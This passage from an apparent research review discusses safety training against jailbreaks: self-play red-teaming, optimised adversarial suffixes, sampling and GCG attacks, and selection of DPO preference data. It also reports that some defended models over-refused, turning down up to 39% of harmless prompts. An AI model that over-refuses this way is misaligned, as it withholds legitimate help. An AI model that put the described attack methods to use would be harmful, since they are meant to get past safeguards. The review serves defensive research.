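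One of their ablations casts some doubt on variety as the whole explanation. Self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks, yet the resulting 14-billion-parameter defender was nearly as safe as the one trained with reasoning (30.8% against 27.2% on WildJailbreak, and 3.1% against 4.6% on HarmBench). Removing the reasoning also changed how the defender responds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. On Llama-3.1-8B, the version without reasoning answered only 52.8% of disguised harmless requests, compared with 93.6% for the full method. Training on narrow attacks may have led that model to refuse anything that looked suspicious.

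Harder attacks aren't necessarily better training data. Ge and colleagues tried optimised suffixes in place of their attacker's prompts. The suffixes drew the most unsafe responses in the first round, but their effect faded after one round of training, and the resulting model was only moderately safer on ordinary prompts. The suffixes look so odd that the model could probably learn to spot them without learning much about harm.

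Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, control variety more directly, though with fixed datasets. They represent each preference pair by the difference between the model's hidden states for the chosen and rejected responses. From this they calculate the pair's strength q and its similarity K to other pairs, and they favour sets with a large determinant. For two pairs the determinant is

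q₁² · q₂² · (1 − K²)

so a second pair with a similarity of 0.95 to the first adds only about a tenth as much as an unrelated one of the same strength. They chose subsets from 259,000 safety pairs and trained Llama-3.2-3B on them. The figures are average attack success rates over four benchmarks:

| Selection | 10,000 pairs | 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 19.1% | 18.9% |
| Strongest pairs | 9.2% | 3.9% |
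| Strong and varied pairs | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Selective DPO | 6.4% | 8.4% |

Variety halved attack success in the smaller set but made little difference in the larger one, perhaps because 30,000 strong pairs already include most of that variety. The experiment compares varied pairs with strong pairs, which are mostly easy, so it doesn't show whether varied pairs work better than hard ones.

In the same paper, Selective DPO, which discards the hardest pairs, reduced attack success against Llama-3.1-8B to 0% on three benchmarks, but the model also refused 39% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts. The hard pairs it removes may well include borderline requests, though Zhang and colleagues didn't check this.

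Separating the effect of difficulty from that of coverage would require four training sets of equal size, one for each combination of narrow or varied attacks and low or high difficulty. None of these experiments has that design, so some of the robustness that researchers attribute to rising difficulty may come from broader coverage of attacks.

### Applying the tests to difficulty schedules

The main experiments on schedules and evolving attackers cover the four tests unevenly:

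| Method | Unseen harm categories | New attack families | Adaptive attackers | Harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested scores (Xu and colleagues) | No | No | No | No |
| APASI | No | No | No | No |
| Curri-DPO | No | A small jailbreak test | No | No |
| Staged-Competence | Rare categories, but not absent ones | Five attacks | PAIR | No |
| MART | No, training and test share categories | Prompts from another dataset | Only the attacker used in training | No |
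| Self-RedTeam | Other benchmarks, not split by category | Yes | Three attacks | No |

The two schedules that vary self-generated negatives most directly, requested scores and APASI, have no safety results because their designers aimed for better instruction-following and fewer hallucinations. Staged-Competence has the best record among the schedules, but its negatives come from fixed datasets. The fine-tuning results above concern methods that deepen refusals, so they can't fill the last column. The deeper effect of Staged-Competence on harmful text gives some reason to expect it to do better than DPO there, and the test would take little compute.

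Multi-turn attacks also deserve more attention because they were the hardest to stop in both sets of experiments that included them. *MTSA* (2025) addresses them by extending multi-round red-teaming to conversations.

Even a very low attack success rate leaves a good deal unknown, partly because it depends on how many tries the attacker gets. The sampling attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat took the worst of 49 responses to each request and succeeded on 54.9% of them. If the responses were independent and all requests equally vulnerable, a success rate of 1.6% per response would produce that result. Even with no successes on 200 prompts, the true rate could still be about 1.5%.

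A low attack success rate can also mean that the attack failed for technical reasons. Bach and colleagues report an average success rate of 51% for GCG on the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat, with a standard deviation of 43 points. Qi, Panda and colleagues ran each GCG attack ten times and averaged the three most successful runs. A developer who ran it only once might have concluded that the model was robust when the search had failed.

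The measured gain also depends on the judge. When scored by the reward model that MART used in training, the share of unsafe responses on held-out prompts fell from 31.4% to 4.8%. Human annotators found a smaller drop, from 17.2% to 8.0%.
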